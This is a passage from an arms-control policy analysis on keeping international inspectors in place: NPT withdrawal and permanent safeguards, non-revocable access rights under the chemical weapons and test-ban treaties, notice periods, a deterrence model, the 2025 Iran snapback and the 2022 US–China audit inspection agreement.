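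The United Nations published a later working paper before the 2010 review conference that repeated the principle almost word for word. In 2008 the United States and South Korea jointly called on all states to stop nuclear cooperation with any country that left the NPT, and asked the Security Council to ensure that safeguards continued there. Ford counts Security Council Resolution 1887 as the only result of all these proposals.

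The Council adopted Resolution 1887 unanimously on 24 September 2009. Three of its paragraphs, in the text from the UN Security Council (2009), deal with withdrawal:

- In paragraph 17 the Council "undertakes" to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirms that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving.
- In paragraph 18 it "encourages" exporters to reserve the right to take back nuclear material and equipment, along with any special nuclear material made with them. The right would apply if the buyer ended its safeguards agreement, withdrew from it or was found in non-compliance.
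- In paragraph 20 it "urges" exporters to require that safeguards continue on those same items if the buyer ends its safeguards agreement.

The Council did not adopt the resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, and "encourages" and "urges" are not mandatory terms, so an exporter can ignore both paragraphs without breaking any rule. A buyer is bound only if the exporter writes the conditions into their agreement. Neither paragraph applies to what a state builds by itself, although the EU's proposal would have covered that.

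The Nuclear Suppliers Group, in which exporting countries agree on common rules for nuclear trade, went further in June 2013. Under its guidelines, a supplier should not authorise the transfer of enrichment or reprocessing facilities, equipment or technology unless the buyer has promised "effective safeguards in perpetuity" in an agreement between the two governments. Officials from several member countries told Goldschmidt that they meant to have the buyer promise to conclude a facility-specific safeguards agreement if its comprehensive one ended. If the buyer did not conclude one, the supplier could demand everything back, and would inspect the items itself in the meantime.

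Goldschmidt considers this unrealistic, and he is probably right. The buyer would have to sign a new agreement with the IAEA just after expelling its inspectors. If it didn't, it would have to return the plant or admit inspectors from the supplier's government. Goldschmidt would read the same words as requiring the agreement to be in force before delivery, and the group would not have to change its guidelines to adopt that reading.

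The NPT's members have agreed on nothing further. The Vienna Group of Ten's *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by Australia, Canada, the Netherlands and eight other countries, includes "discouraging withdrawal" among its subjects, and the United Nations (2026) listed measures to address withdrawal among the topics expected at the 2026 review conference. That conference ended in New York on 22 May without an agreed document, the third in a row to do so. According to *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026), the main dispute was over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on it, while Iran rejected it and wanted the conference to condemn the attacks on its facilities. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that Russia,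 China and Iran then blocked even a procedural agreement on improving the review process. The next review conference is in 2031.

### An example: an imported reactor and a home-built enrichment plant

Suppose a state has bought a power reactor and its fuel from abroad and built an enrichment plant with its own designs, parts and uranium. It has a comprehensive safeguards agreement and gives notice that it is leaving the NPT. The inspectors keep all their rights for three months. After that, their rights depend on what the state has already accepted.

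| What the state had accepted | Safeguards on the reactor, its fuel and its plutonium? | Safeguards on the enrichment plant and its uranium? |
|---|---|---|
| Only a comprehensive agreement | No | No |
| An export agreement with continuing safeguards (Resolution 1887, paragraph 20) | Yes | No |
| An export agreement with a right of return (paragraph 18) | No, but the supplier can demand them back | No |
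| The Nuclear Suppliers Group's 2013 condition | No, it applies only to enrichment and reprocessing | No, the plant was not imported |
| A facility-specific agreement for the enrichment plant | No | Yes |
| Facility-specific agreements for all facilities, as in Goldschmidt's standing resolution | Yes | Yes |

The EU's 2005 principle would also have covered both columns, if the parties had made it binding.

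Under the terms in Resolution 1887, safeguards apply to imported material as well as imported equipment. If a state burns its own fuel in an imported reactor, the resulting plutonium is covered because the reactor was imported. If it enriches imported uranium in its own plant, the enriched uranium is covered, although the plant is not. A state that wanted the option of producing material free of safeguards after withdrawal would therefore keep imported material out of its own plant.

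The right of return has limited practical use. A supplier might recover unused fuel, but it cannot ship back a power reactor that has run for years, and a government that refuses inspectors can also refuse to hand over spent fuel. The EU's proposal to freeze such items and dismantle them in place is more practical, but it would still need the state's cooperation.

Covering only the enrichment plant also leaves a gap. The state could lawfully take the spent fuel from its reactor and build a reprocessing plant to extract the plutonium.

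Iran's situation resembles the example. Russia supplied equipment and fuel for the Bushehr power plant, but Iran built its enrichment plants outside any export agreement of this kind. Even if Russia's contract required permanent safeguards, they would preserve access to Bushehr, the only site where Iran has admitted inspectors since February 2026, but not to the enriched uranium that worries the IAEA most.

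### Would permanent safeguards make any difference?

Goldschmidt argues that a government willing to leave the NPT would not necessarily ignore a facility-specific agreement too, because leaving can be lawful and sometimes even legitimate. Breaking a permanent agreement would always be a violation, which the IAEA could report to the Security Council. He expects that a government already facing trouble over its withdrawal would hesitate to add a clear breach and the lasting sanctions that could follow. If it respected the agreement, it would have to build new plants for its weapons programme, which would give other states more time to react.

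The argument about time is more convincing, although the extra months help only if somebody notices the new plant. Without an additional protocol, inspectors would be watching the old plant while construction went on elsewhere. The prediction about sanctions is weaker because the Council can already act against a threat to peace without proof of a breach. A permanent agreement would give it a clearer case but no new power. Goldschmidt himself regards states' hope that a friendly Council member will veto action as one of the greatest obstacles to deterring them. Permanent safeguards would probably not have stopped North Korea, but they might restrain a government that had planned to rely on its withdrawal being lawful.

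Countries that have no intention of leaving have asked why they should sign. Goldschmidt answers that nobody can guarantee a country's policy forever, and that a dormant agreement costs almost nothing to maintain. But the main benefit of signing is the example it sets for other countries, so each government has little reason to hurry. In March 2014 a group that included Germany and the Netherlands declared that material acquired under the NPT must stay under safeguards after withdrawal. Goldschmidt had asked those two countries in 2008 to sign agreements for their own enrichment plants, and he was still asking a year after the declaration.

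Other governments object to a double standard, since permanent inspection would add to the duties of countries that have already given up nuclear weapons. Goldschmidt takes this seriously because states are less likely to respect a rule they think is unfair. He proposes that the countries promoting the rule accept it first, but his 2015 article is inconsistent about who should begin. In it he asks the nuclear-weapon states to go first, and also says that the non-nuclear members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group need to do so. Accepting the rule would also constrain the nuclear-weapon states little, because they would choose which plants to list and could go on making weapons elsewhere. In 2008 he complained that the suppliers had lost their credibility by making an exception for India, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT.

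Ford supports permanent safeguards, but he thinks it is unfair to change a treaty's terms after states have joined it with an express right to leave. He also thinks some future withdrawal could be justified. He asks whether anyone could tell Poland, South Korea or Taiwan to give up its existence for the sake of non-proliferation if American alliances had collapsed and Russia or China was about to invade. He says a 1996 opinion of the International Court of Justice made clear that a state could lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake, but the court said it could not conclude definitively whether such use would be lawful.

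Ford says that permanent safeguards would leave the right to withdraw intact. Formally they would, but they would remove much of the practical value of leaving for a country facing invasion, which would most want to use its existing plants because it would have no time to build others. Ford argues that such cases would be extremely rare and that no withdrawal so far, actual or threatened, comes close. A drafter who accepted his argument could limit the strictest terms to states already found in violation, as Goldschmidt did in 2008.

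### Why governments have not acted

Ford blames Iran for wanting to keep its own exit from the treaty easy, and he suspects that the leaders of Saudi Arabia and Turkey want the same for their countries, especially if Iran leaves first. He also blames Russia and China, which he thinks tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it mainly threatens the United States and its allies, and he points to China's protection of North Korea in the Council.

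Many members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, object for a different reason. They consider the NPT unfair because five states have kept their weapons, and they do not want to be locked into it while those states fail to disarm. Supporters of stricter rules have tried, without much success, to reassure them by targeting only states that have already violated the treaty. Ford accepts that the movement's view is sincere, but he thinks it misreads the NPT and overlooks how much its own members gain when their neighbours have no nuclear weapons.

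He also describes how the parties have avoided even the question of whether North Korea has left the treaty. At their conferences, officials have kept its name plate behind the chair's desk, because displaying or discarding it would imply an answer.

Ford is a former American official, and his account is too easy on the United States and its friends. Russia and China did vote for Resolution 1887, although it committed them to little, and Russia opposes an Iranian withdrawal. The American-led negotiations with Iran produced a deal without the permanent safeguards that Goldschmidt had recommended. Commercial rivalry has probably played a part as well. In 2008 Goldschmidt said that Russia, France, the United States and China were competing for nuclear cooperation agreements around the world, and warned suppliers against offering looser conditions to win business. According to Ford, only the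 United States and Japan made an additional protocol a firm condition of supply, while China, France, Russia and South Korea did not.

Ford sees little chance of agreement at the UN, so he wants like-minded governments to act on their own. They could pass laws that automatically impose sanctions when a state leaves the treaty after a violation. They could write a right of return into every nuclear cooperation agreement, and treat a buyer's refusal to accept one as a sign that it may want weapons. They could also make a dormant facility-specific agreement a condition of supply. He concedes that this would be less effective than a binding Council resolution. It would also do little to restrain a state that built its own enrichment plant and did not need foreign suppliers. But no permanent member could veto it, and Germany, Japan and the Netherlands could sign agreements for their own plants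 without waiting for other countries.

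## Which access rights must the inspected party be unable to withdraw?

An agreement most needs to protect the rights whose loss destroys evidence. These are the rights to keep cameras and seals in place, send their data to storage abroad, receive warning of events that happen only once, and take a last inventory before the host leaves the agreement. The host can have some control over other rights. Inspectors can make up a postponed visit to a sealed store, and an inspectorate can replace an inspector the host rejects, provided the host cannot reject inspectors too often.

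An access right should be non-revocable if losing it would destroy knowledge that nobody can rebuild, the host can withhold the access by acting alone, and no source outside the host's control can replace it. The host can withhold almost everything except information that has already left the country, so the first and third conditions usually decide whether a right qualifies.

### Notice and declarations

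A late inventory report usually does little permanent harm, because inspectors can still count the material when the report arrives. Late warning of an event can do much more harm, because the event may destroy evidence. After North Korea unloaded its reactor in 1994, no later declaration could restore the evidence of the reactor's history. Satellites can only partly substitute for timely warning.

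The host should be unable to withdraw from its duty to warn inspectors before taking irreversible steps, such as refuelling a reactor, dismantling equipment or moving a sealed stock. The IAEA already lists the equipment, systems and structures essential to each facility's operation. An agreement could require the host to give notice before altering anything on such a list, while leaving it free to make ordinary repairs. The first inventory also needs protection, because inspectors compare all later findings with it. Negotiators can secure it by withholding the agreement's benefits until the host has delivered the inventory and inspectors have checked it.

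Nobody can force a government to write a truthful declaration, but a deadline makes it easier to act when a government doesn't answer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state has 10 days to answer another member's question about its compliance, and under the test-ban treaty it has 48 hours. In both treaties, a dissatisfied state can then take the matter to the Executive Council, a smaller body of elected members. A stricter agreement could give inspectors an automatic right to visit when an answer is late.

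### Visits that the host cannot refuse

Routine visits are the safest kind of access to let the inspected party withdraw. If the seals hold and the cameras keep running, inspectors who arrive two weeks late can still establish what happened while they were away. Delaying a visit to a suspect site is riskier, because the host can use the time to clear the site.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has the strongest rules for such visits. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place on another member's territory. Article IX obliges the other state to permit it and includes no right to refuse (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*). The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of all its members decide within 12 hours that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the requesting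 state nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) gives the Council's size as 41, so stopping an inspection takes 31 votes.

The convention also limits how long the host can delay. The timetable, in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, runs from the inspectors' arrival at an airport or other point of entry:

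- At least 12 hours before arrival, the host learns which site they want to see.
- By hour 12, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site.
- By hour 24, it must accept the boundary the accuser has drawn around the site or propose a wider one.
- By hour 36, it must have brought the inspectors to the boundary. They then watch the exits themselves, and can take air and soil samples in a band up to 50 metres wide around the site.
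- By hour 108, it must let them inside the area the accuser asked for. If the two sides have argued about the boundary for 72 hours at the site, the host's version becomes final, but the inspectors still get into the original area.
- The inspection can last 84 hours, or longer if the host agrees.

A host that uses all the time allowed can keep inspectors outside the site for five days after it learns of the visit. Nobody has to record what leaves the site on the first day, and the host may keep the record itself on the second. Inspectors can examine departing vehicles, but not people or their private cars. They would therefore probably find a production line, but might miss a small stock or a box of papers.

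Inside the site, the host can insist on managed access. It may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and restrict chemical analysis to whether listed chemicals or their breakdown products are present. It can also ask the inspectors to enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the accusation. It may not use its right to protect secrets to conceal a violation. The inspectors report how much access they received.

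### Why nobody has requested a challenge inspection

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Yet American officials have accused other members of violations, and Cuba has accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay.

This is partly because the accuser takes most of the risk. It must put its name to the request and supply the information behind its suspicion, which could expose an intelligence source. If the host removes the evidence before the inspectors arrive, they may find nothing, and the host can then claim that the inspection cleared it. The Council also reviews whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection, and can consider charging it for some of the cost. A government with its own chemical plants or military laboratories may also expect the accused to request an inspection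 in return.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention's inspections, can also use less confrontational procedures, such as the fact-finding mission it sent after a chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma on 7 April 2018. The United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested a challenge inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target.

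Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the reluctance to great powers that protect the suspect, and Syria had Russia's protection. But Russia would have needed 30 other Council members to vote with it to stop a challenge inspection. A protector's influence probably comes from what it can do to the accuser and from its power to block penalties after the inspectors report. The voting rule protects the inspectors' entry, but a government may see little point in proving a violation if nobody will punish it.

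A right that the host cannot refuse is of little use if invoking it takes political courage. Inspectors could make a set number of short-notice visits each year to places they choose, so that no visit would imply an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose something similar for AI, where unusual computing activity would automatically trigger an inspection.

### The test-ban treaty's opposite rule

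Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, a state that requests an inspection needs at least 30 votes in favour from the Executive Council before the inspection can begin, according to the text published by CTBTO (2023), the body preparing to carry out the treaty. The Council will have 51 members, so 22 of them can prevent an inspection by voting against it or abstaining. The Council must decide within 96 hours of the request.

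| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Test-ban treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | 41 | 51 |
| What happens without a vote | The inspection goes ahead | There is no inspection |
| Votes needed | 31 to stop it | 30 to start it |
| Time to decide | 12 hours | 96 hours |
| Longest inspection | 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more | 60 days, plus up to 70 more if the Council agrees |

Under the test-ban treaty, an inspection is harder to stop once it has begun. A host with enough allies on the Council can prevent one from starting. After it starts, the inspectors must send the Council a progress report within 25 days, and their work continues unless a majority of all the members, at least 26, votes within 72 hours to end it.

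The voting rules differ partly because the inspections do. Under the test-ban treaty, inspectors may search for traces of an underground explosion for months and, with the Council's approval, drill for samples. Sensors abroad will usually have detected the explosion already, so less information is lost if the inspection doesn't happen. An inspectorate without such sensors has a greater need for the chemical convention's rule. Neither voting rule has been used in a real case, and the test-ban treaty is not in force.

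### Cameras, seals and their data

Cameras and seals most need protection, because a host can break continuity of knowledge in minutes and nobody can recover the missing information afterwards. An agreement should therefore prohibit the host from removing them during any dispute, suspension or notice period, and require it to let inspectors repair a broken device within days.

Drafters can do more to protect the data by having recordings sent abroad often. If a camera transmits once a day, a host that cuts the connection can withhold at most the last day's recording, compared with three months of recordings if inspectors collect them quarterly. Iran's 2021 arrangement failed because Iran kept all the recordings. A host worried about secrets could encrypt the recordings before they leave and deposit the key with a third party, so that at least the files would survive a dispute.

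Access is even safer under the test-ban treaty. Governments own and operate the monitoring stations on their soil, but the treaty's International Data Centre stores all the raw and processed data, and every member has equal access to it. A government that switched off its station could not recall the data that more than a hundred other governments were already entitled to copy.

### Inspectors, samples and records

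A state can block an inspection by rejecting the proposed inspectors or denying them visas. The *General Rules of Verification* on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site address most of these practical obstacles in advance. A proposed inspector counts as accepted unless the state objects in writing within 30 days. The state must then issue the inspector a multiple-entry visa valid for at least two years. The *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* gives a state 48 hours to issue a visa once an accepted inspector applies.

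Inspectors also need to reach the country. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires each member to give the OPCW a standing clearance number for its aircraft and to designate enough points of entry for a team to reach any site within 12 hours. Standing clearances would make refusing to admit an inspection flight a clear breach instead of a side effect of sanctions, though they could not stop a government from closing its airspace, the obstacle Russia complained of in 2022.

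It is more important to make access to samples and records non-revocable than the choice of inspectors, because a host can repaint a laboratory or burn a logbook, and hardly any outside source can replace the lost evidence. Iraq's 1991 standoff with inspectors in a car park was over documents. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors' papers the same protection as a diplomat's and makes their samples inviolable too. Inspectors analyse samples on site where possible, but they can send them abroad when they consider it necessary, and at least two approved laboratories must then examine them. To protect the host, the convention allows it a duplicate of every sample, which lets it challenge the result without preventing the test.

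### A last inventory, and the ranking

A final inspection would record what a departing state possesses on the day its obligations end. Without that record, a government that later offers to return can make a false declaration undetected, because nobody can distinguish what it made lawfully after leaving from what it had hidden before. The NPT, the model comprehensive safeguards agreement, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test-ban treaty do not provide for such an inspection.

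Drafters could let a withdrawal from the treaty take effect only after inspectors have had, for example, 30 days of full access. Counting days of access is safer than waiting for inspectors to declare themselves satisfied, which would let them keep a state in the treaty indefinitely. Drafters could also adopt the Chemical Weapons Convention's procedure for recording an inspection. Within 24 hours of finishing, the team gives the host its preliminary findings in writing, with a list of every sample and document it is taking away, and both sides sign.

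| Right | Is the lost knowledge gone for good? | Can the host withhold it alone? | Does an outside source replace it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice and declarations | Yes, for the first inventory and one-off events | Yes | Satellites show construction, not quantities | Non-revocable for irreversible steps; routine reports can be late |
| Routine visits | Rarely, while seals and cameras work | Yes | Partly | The host may postpone, up to a fixed limit |
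| Short-notice visits | Often, because the host can clear the site | Yes | Rarely | Non-revocable |
| Cameras and seals | Yes | Yes | No | Non-revocable |
| Data transmission and storage abroad | Yes, if the host has the only copy | Only data not yet sent | No | Non-revocable |
| Appointment and visas | Some experience is lost | Yes | Other inspectors can | Visas non-revocable; the host may reject individuals, within limits |
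| Samples and records | Often | Until they leave the country | Rarely | Non-revocable; the host keeps duplicates |
| Final inspection on exit | Yes | Yes | No | Non-revocable, and a condition of leaving |

Negotiators who cannot obtain everything should begin with cameras, seals and data transmission, because inspectors lose evidence every day these are off. Warning of irreversible steps comes next, followed by the final inventory. Short-notice visits and samples rank lower only because a host has less chance to hide anything at a known site if it leaves the monitoring equipment alone. If the main worry is a secret site with no cameras, short-notice visits should come first. Inspectors need visas for every visit, but visas come last because replacement inspectors can do most of the work.

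### How long should the notice period be?

A notice period should be longer than the time needed to detect a violation and respond to it, and inspectors should keep working throughout. If the period is shorter, a state can announce its departure, start cheating and be free of inspectors before anyone has reacted.

The IAEA has estimated one part of that time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a weapon. For these "conversion times", the agency assumes that the necessary plants exist, that workers have tested the process and that the weapon's other parts are ready. It excludes the time needed to transport the material or assemble the weapon. The agency also uses a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one weapon. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium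 containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

| Material | Conversion time | Traditional IAEA goal for detecting a loss |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | 3–12 months | One year |

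*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the principle behind the goals, that detection time should roughly match conversion time. The agency can accept longer times in countries where it has concluded there is no undeclared material or activity. Even when inspectors meet the goals, they may discover a loss just as the metal is ready, or possibly two or three weeks later for separated material. The goals include no time for governments to respond.

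Suppose a state stores spent fuel containing 40 kilograms of plutonium, or five significant quantities, and inspectors check it every three months. The day after a visit, the state gives notice that it is leaving the NPT, and that night it secretly removes the fuel. On the normal schedule, the inspectors return around day 90, so they might not discover the removal until the three-month notice runs out and they lose their right of access.

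Suppose the agreement also requires a full inventory within 14 days of any notice of withdrawal. The inspectors find the loss by day 14, and the state has a week to explain it. In 1993 the IAEA's Board took 20 days after North Korea's notice to report the country to the Security Council, which took about 40 more to adopt a resolution. At that pace the Board would report the loss on day 41 and the Council would act around day 81, leaving about ten days of a three-month notice period for its decision to have any effect. If sanctions or negotiations needed another six months to work, the whole process would take about 260 days, which would fit within a one-year notice period.

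The six months are an assumption, and probably an optimistic one. North Korea faced no UN sanctions until 13 years after its first notice.

A year's notice would not prevent the state from making a bomb. It could turn the stolen plutonium into metal between day 30 and day 90, possibly before the Council had met. A year's notice would still keep inspectors legally in place to look for the fuel, and the state would remain bound by its promise not to make weapons while others decided what to do. A state could convert separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium within days or weeks, so no notice period gives governments enough time. The agreement has to limit how much of this material the state holds, or keep it in another country.

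Drafters could count only the days when inspectors have access toward the notice period for withdrawal, so that a state that expelled them would remain bound at least until it let them back in. A government determined to leave would ignore this rule, but it could no longer claim that its withdrawal was lawful.

### What the host should still control

Governments will not accept an inspection regime in which they control nothing, and some of their concerns are legitimate. The safest powers to leave them are those that let them change how an inspection happens but not whether it happens. Deadlines should keep running while a government uses these powers.

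**Objecting to an inspector.** A host may have good reason to think that an inspector is a spy. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets it object at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the host has received notice of an inspection, it cannot remove anyone from the team. It must also accept enough inspectors to allow rotation, and if its objections hamper the work, the Director-General refers the matter to the Executive Council. These rules would have slowed Iran's removal of experienced IAEA inspectors in 2023 but might not have prevented it, because the convention doesn't limit the number of objections. A tighter rule would allow a few objections each year and keep the rejected inspector in post until the host had accepted a replacement with the same speciality.

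Inspectors should follow the site's safety rules and should not operate its equipment, as the Chemical Weapons Convention already provides. But a host can invent a danger, so an agreement could recognise only rules that already applied to the host's own staff, and let an independent engineer examine any new hazard within a few days. If the danger was real, the host would have to offer a substitute for access, such as a robot, a camera or a sample taken by its own workers while inspectors watched. The restriction would expire on a fixed date unless the engineer renewed it.

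The host should be able to shroud items unrelated to the agreement, but it should have to prove that they are unrelated. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can lift part of a cover or let inspectors look into a room from the doorway. The host decides whether to lift a cover, which is a weakness of the convention. An agreement could instead require the host to offer at least one alternative to full access from an agreed list, and treat the item as unverified if it offers none.

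The Chemical Weapons Convention lets the host examine the inspectors' instruments on arrival and exclude any that lack the OPCW's authentication or do not match their approved description. After the reports of hidden antennas in Iraq, few governments would give up this power. The examination may not extend the inspection's deadlines, so the host gains no extra time by searching slowly. Approving the instruments beforehand also reduces disputes on arrival.

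Host officials can accompany inspectors and attend interviews with staff, but they must not delay the team. They may object to a question as irrelevant. If the chief inspector insists that it is relevant, the team submits it in writing for a reply and can record any refusal in its report. An escort may still intimidate a witness, which is why the Security Council demanded private interviews in Iraq in 2002. Few governments would agree to private interviews voluntarily, so inspectors should rely more on records and samples than on what employees say in front of officials.

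## What makes a party keep inspectors when it wants them gone?

A government that wants inspectors gone will usually keep them only while it would lose more by expelling them than it could gain by working unseen. The most reliable deterrent is the automatic loss of a benefit the government already has. The threat of such a loss led China to open its audit firms to American inspectors in 2022. But the automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025 did not get inspectors into the bombed nuclear sites, partly because Iran had little left to lose.

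### A simple model

Let *G* be what the host would gain by acting unseen. Let *p* be the probability that other states respond to an expulsion, *C* what their response would cost the host, and *B* the benefits the host would forfeit at once. The host expels the inspectors if

*G* > (*p* × *C*) + *B*

The numbers below are invented, in arbitrary units, and *G* is 50 throughout.

| Arrangement | *p* | *C* | *p* × *C* | *B* | Expected loss | What the host does |
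|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe sanctions that need a vote | 10% | 200 | 20 | 5 | 25 | Expels |
| Sanctions twice as severe | 10% | 400 | 40 | 5 | 45 | Expels |
| Moderate sanctions, almost certain | 90% | 60 | 54 | 5 | 59 | Keeps the inspectors |
| No sanctions, but aid stops the day inspectors leave | 0% | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 | Keeps the inspectors |

The formula gives a 10 percent chance of losing 200 the same weight as a sure loss of 20. In practice, the sure loss deters more, for reasons not included in the formula.

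The probability of a penalty, *p*, tends to fall as its severity, *C*, rises, because the states that have to approve a severe penalty also worry about it. Mutalov recounts that in July 2006 Russia and China insisted that the Security Council's first resolution on North Korea's missile tests stay outside Chapter VII of the UN Charter. They feared that the United States would treat a Chapter VII resolution as a licence to enforce it alone, by economic or military means. If doubling the sanctions in the table from 200 to 400 also halved their probability, the expected loss would still be 20.

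Uncertain penalties also come late. North Korea faced no UN sanctions until almost four years after it expelled inspectors in 2002, and Mutalov says the Council held back in 2003 to leave room for diplomacy. If a government counts a loss one year away at 80 percent of its value, it would count a loss four years away at about 41 percent, so an expected loss of 20 would feel like about 8. In the meantime, the host can also try to lower *p* by seeking the support of a permanent member of the Council, though it may overestimate how much protection that support provides.

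A host that wants inspectors gone compares the punishment it expects for expelling them with what it expects to happen if it keeps them. If it thinks the same sanctions are 50 percent likely after an expulsion and 40 percent likely anyway, only the 10-point difference deters it, so a penalty of 100 deters it no more than a certain penalty of 10 would. Iraq was close to this position in 1997, when it had reason to think that sanctions would continue whatever it did.

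Time also matters, because *B* includes only benefits still to come. Suppose the host receives aid worth 12 a year for six years and faces no other penalty for expelling inspectors. At the start, it would forfeit 72 by expelling them. After two years it would forfeit 48, which is less than the 50 it would gain, so it would be better off expelling them. Benefits should therefore continue for as long as the inspections do, since a large payment at signing gives the host no reason to keep inspectors later.

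An automatic penalty still leaves some discretion, because somebody has to make the finding that triggers it. According to Mutalov, the IAEA's Board deliberately avoided the word "non-compliance" in its February 1993 resolution on North Korea, since that finding would have obliged it to report the country to the Security Council. Officials may hesitate to make a finding if they cannot control what follows. A simple factual trigger, such as a refused visit on a recorded date, leaves them less room to avoid making one.

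In this model, no penalty deters a host that believes its survival is at stake, because *G* then exceeds any loss others can impose. The model also assumes a single decision, but Iran reduced access in small steps, and other governments did not think any one of them was worth a crisis.

### How snapback reverses the veto

The Security Council's usual difficulty is that one permanent member can block sanctions. When the Council endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in Resolution 2231, it suspended its earlier sanctions and designed a way to bring them back that a veto could not stop:

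1. Any state taking part in the deal notifies the Council that it believes there has been "significant non-performance" of the commitments.
2. Council members have ten days to submit a draft resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If none does, the Council's president must submit one.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notice.
4. If it has not adopted the draft by then, the old sanctions resolutions apply again as they did before.

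The draft would keep sanctions on Iran lifted, so a veto by the United States, Britain or France is enough to restore them, and Russia and China cannot use their vetoes to protect Iran. The state that gave notice can withdraw it during the 30 days, which gives it something to bargain with.

Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025. They had offered to postpone the step if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September, a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four of the nine Council votes it needed, so nobody had to veto it. A week later the Council rejected a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions until 18 April 2026 (text in Jewish Virtual Library, *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231*, 2025). The sanctions returned on the evening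 of 27 September in New York (28 September GMT).

The three governments had only to state their belief that Iran was in "significant non-performance", and the UN sanctions returned because the Security Council did not act. The Council made no finding of non-performance, although JURIST's *UN Security Council revives Iran sanctions after breaches of nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (2025) reports that the sanctions were revived after such a determination.

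### Was the 2025 snapback valid?

The United Nations' *Implementation of Security Council resolution 2231 (2015)* (2025) records both sides' letters. Iran argued that the three European states could not use the mechanism because they had failed to keep their "key commitments" under the deal. Russia added that the deal's joint commission had never agreed to start the dispute procedure that was supposed to come first. The Europeans replied that they had started the procedure on 14 January 2020 and that the deal's coordinator had confirmed this the same day. China, Iran and Russia called the notice "null and void" and declared that all of Resolution 2231 had ended on schedule on 18 October 2025.

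The Europeans have the better argument on the text. Paragraph 11 of the resolution requires notice from a participant and contains no reference to the joint commission's consent. The objection about their own conduct is stronger, since Iran lost most of the promised trade after the United States left the deal in 2018. But the resolution has no clause removing a participant's right to give notice if it performs badly, and no court has ruled on the point. UN staff told member states that the sanctions were back in force, and Russia denied that there was any basis for re-establishing the committee that had overseen them.

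A similar dispute in 2020 had the opposite result. The United States tried to trigger snapback two years after leaving the deal. In a letter published by the United Nations (2020), it argued that the resolution gave it a "fixed right" to do so by naming it as a participant, and that leaving a non-binding political arrangement could not change that right. Almost all the other Council members disagreed, including Britain and France, and the Council's president took no action. Drafters can avoid both kinds of dispute by listing who may give notice and stating whether a state that leaves or breaks the agreement loses that power.

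### Did snapback restore access?

Threatening to restore sanctions on Iran achieved more than restoring them did. Twelve days after the Europeans gave notice, Iran signed the Cairo agreement on inspections. Foreign Minister Araghchi warned that Iran would end the agreement if the sanctions returned, and Iran ended it in November. According to the United Nations report, the IAEA still had no information on the state of Iran's enriched uranium as of 18 October.

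In the model's terms, the sanctions added little to what Iran was already losing. Since 2018 the United States had penalised foreign companies for buying Iranian oil, and Russia and China, which reject the snapback, did not intend to enforce it. By restoring the sanctions, the Europeans had also used up their main threat. Readmitting inspectors might win Iran relief, but only through a new Council decision, which the United States, Britain or France could veto.

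Snapback was automatic only after a party gave notice. Iran began cutting access in February 2021, and the Europeans waited four and a half years to give notice, probably because doing so would have ended the deal. They had to decide whether to use the mechanism because it was about to expire. A better design would automatically withdraw a small part of the benefit after the first refusal, withdraw more each month, and restore it all without a vote once inspectors certified that they had regained access.

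### How American inspectors got into Chinese audit firms

In a dispute over company accounts, the United States obtained inspections by tying them to a benefit. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002, after the Enron fraud, to inspect the auditors of every company listed on an American stock exchange. For more than a decade, China cited sovereignty and state secrets to keep the board from fully inspecting firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, while Chinese companies continued to raise money in New York.

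In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese café chain listed on Nasdaq, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act became law. It required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government's position kept the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from fully inspecting the company's auditor for three years in a row. The board's inability to inspect was enough to trigger the ban, even if it found no fraud.

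In December 2021 the board found that it could not inspect completely in mainland China or Hong Kong, which started the count for about 200 companies. On 26 August 2022 it signed an agreement with the Chinese authorities. Under the agreement, the board alone would choose which firms and audits to examine. Its inspectors would see complete working papers, keep what they needed, and be able to interview any of the staff involved. They could view but not keep some sensitive items, such as personal data.

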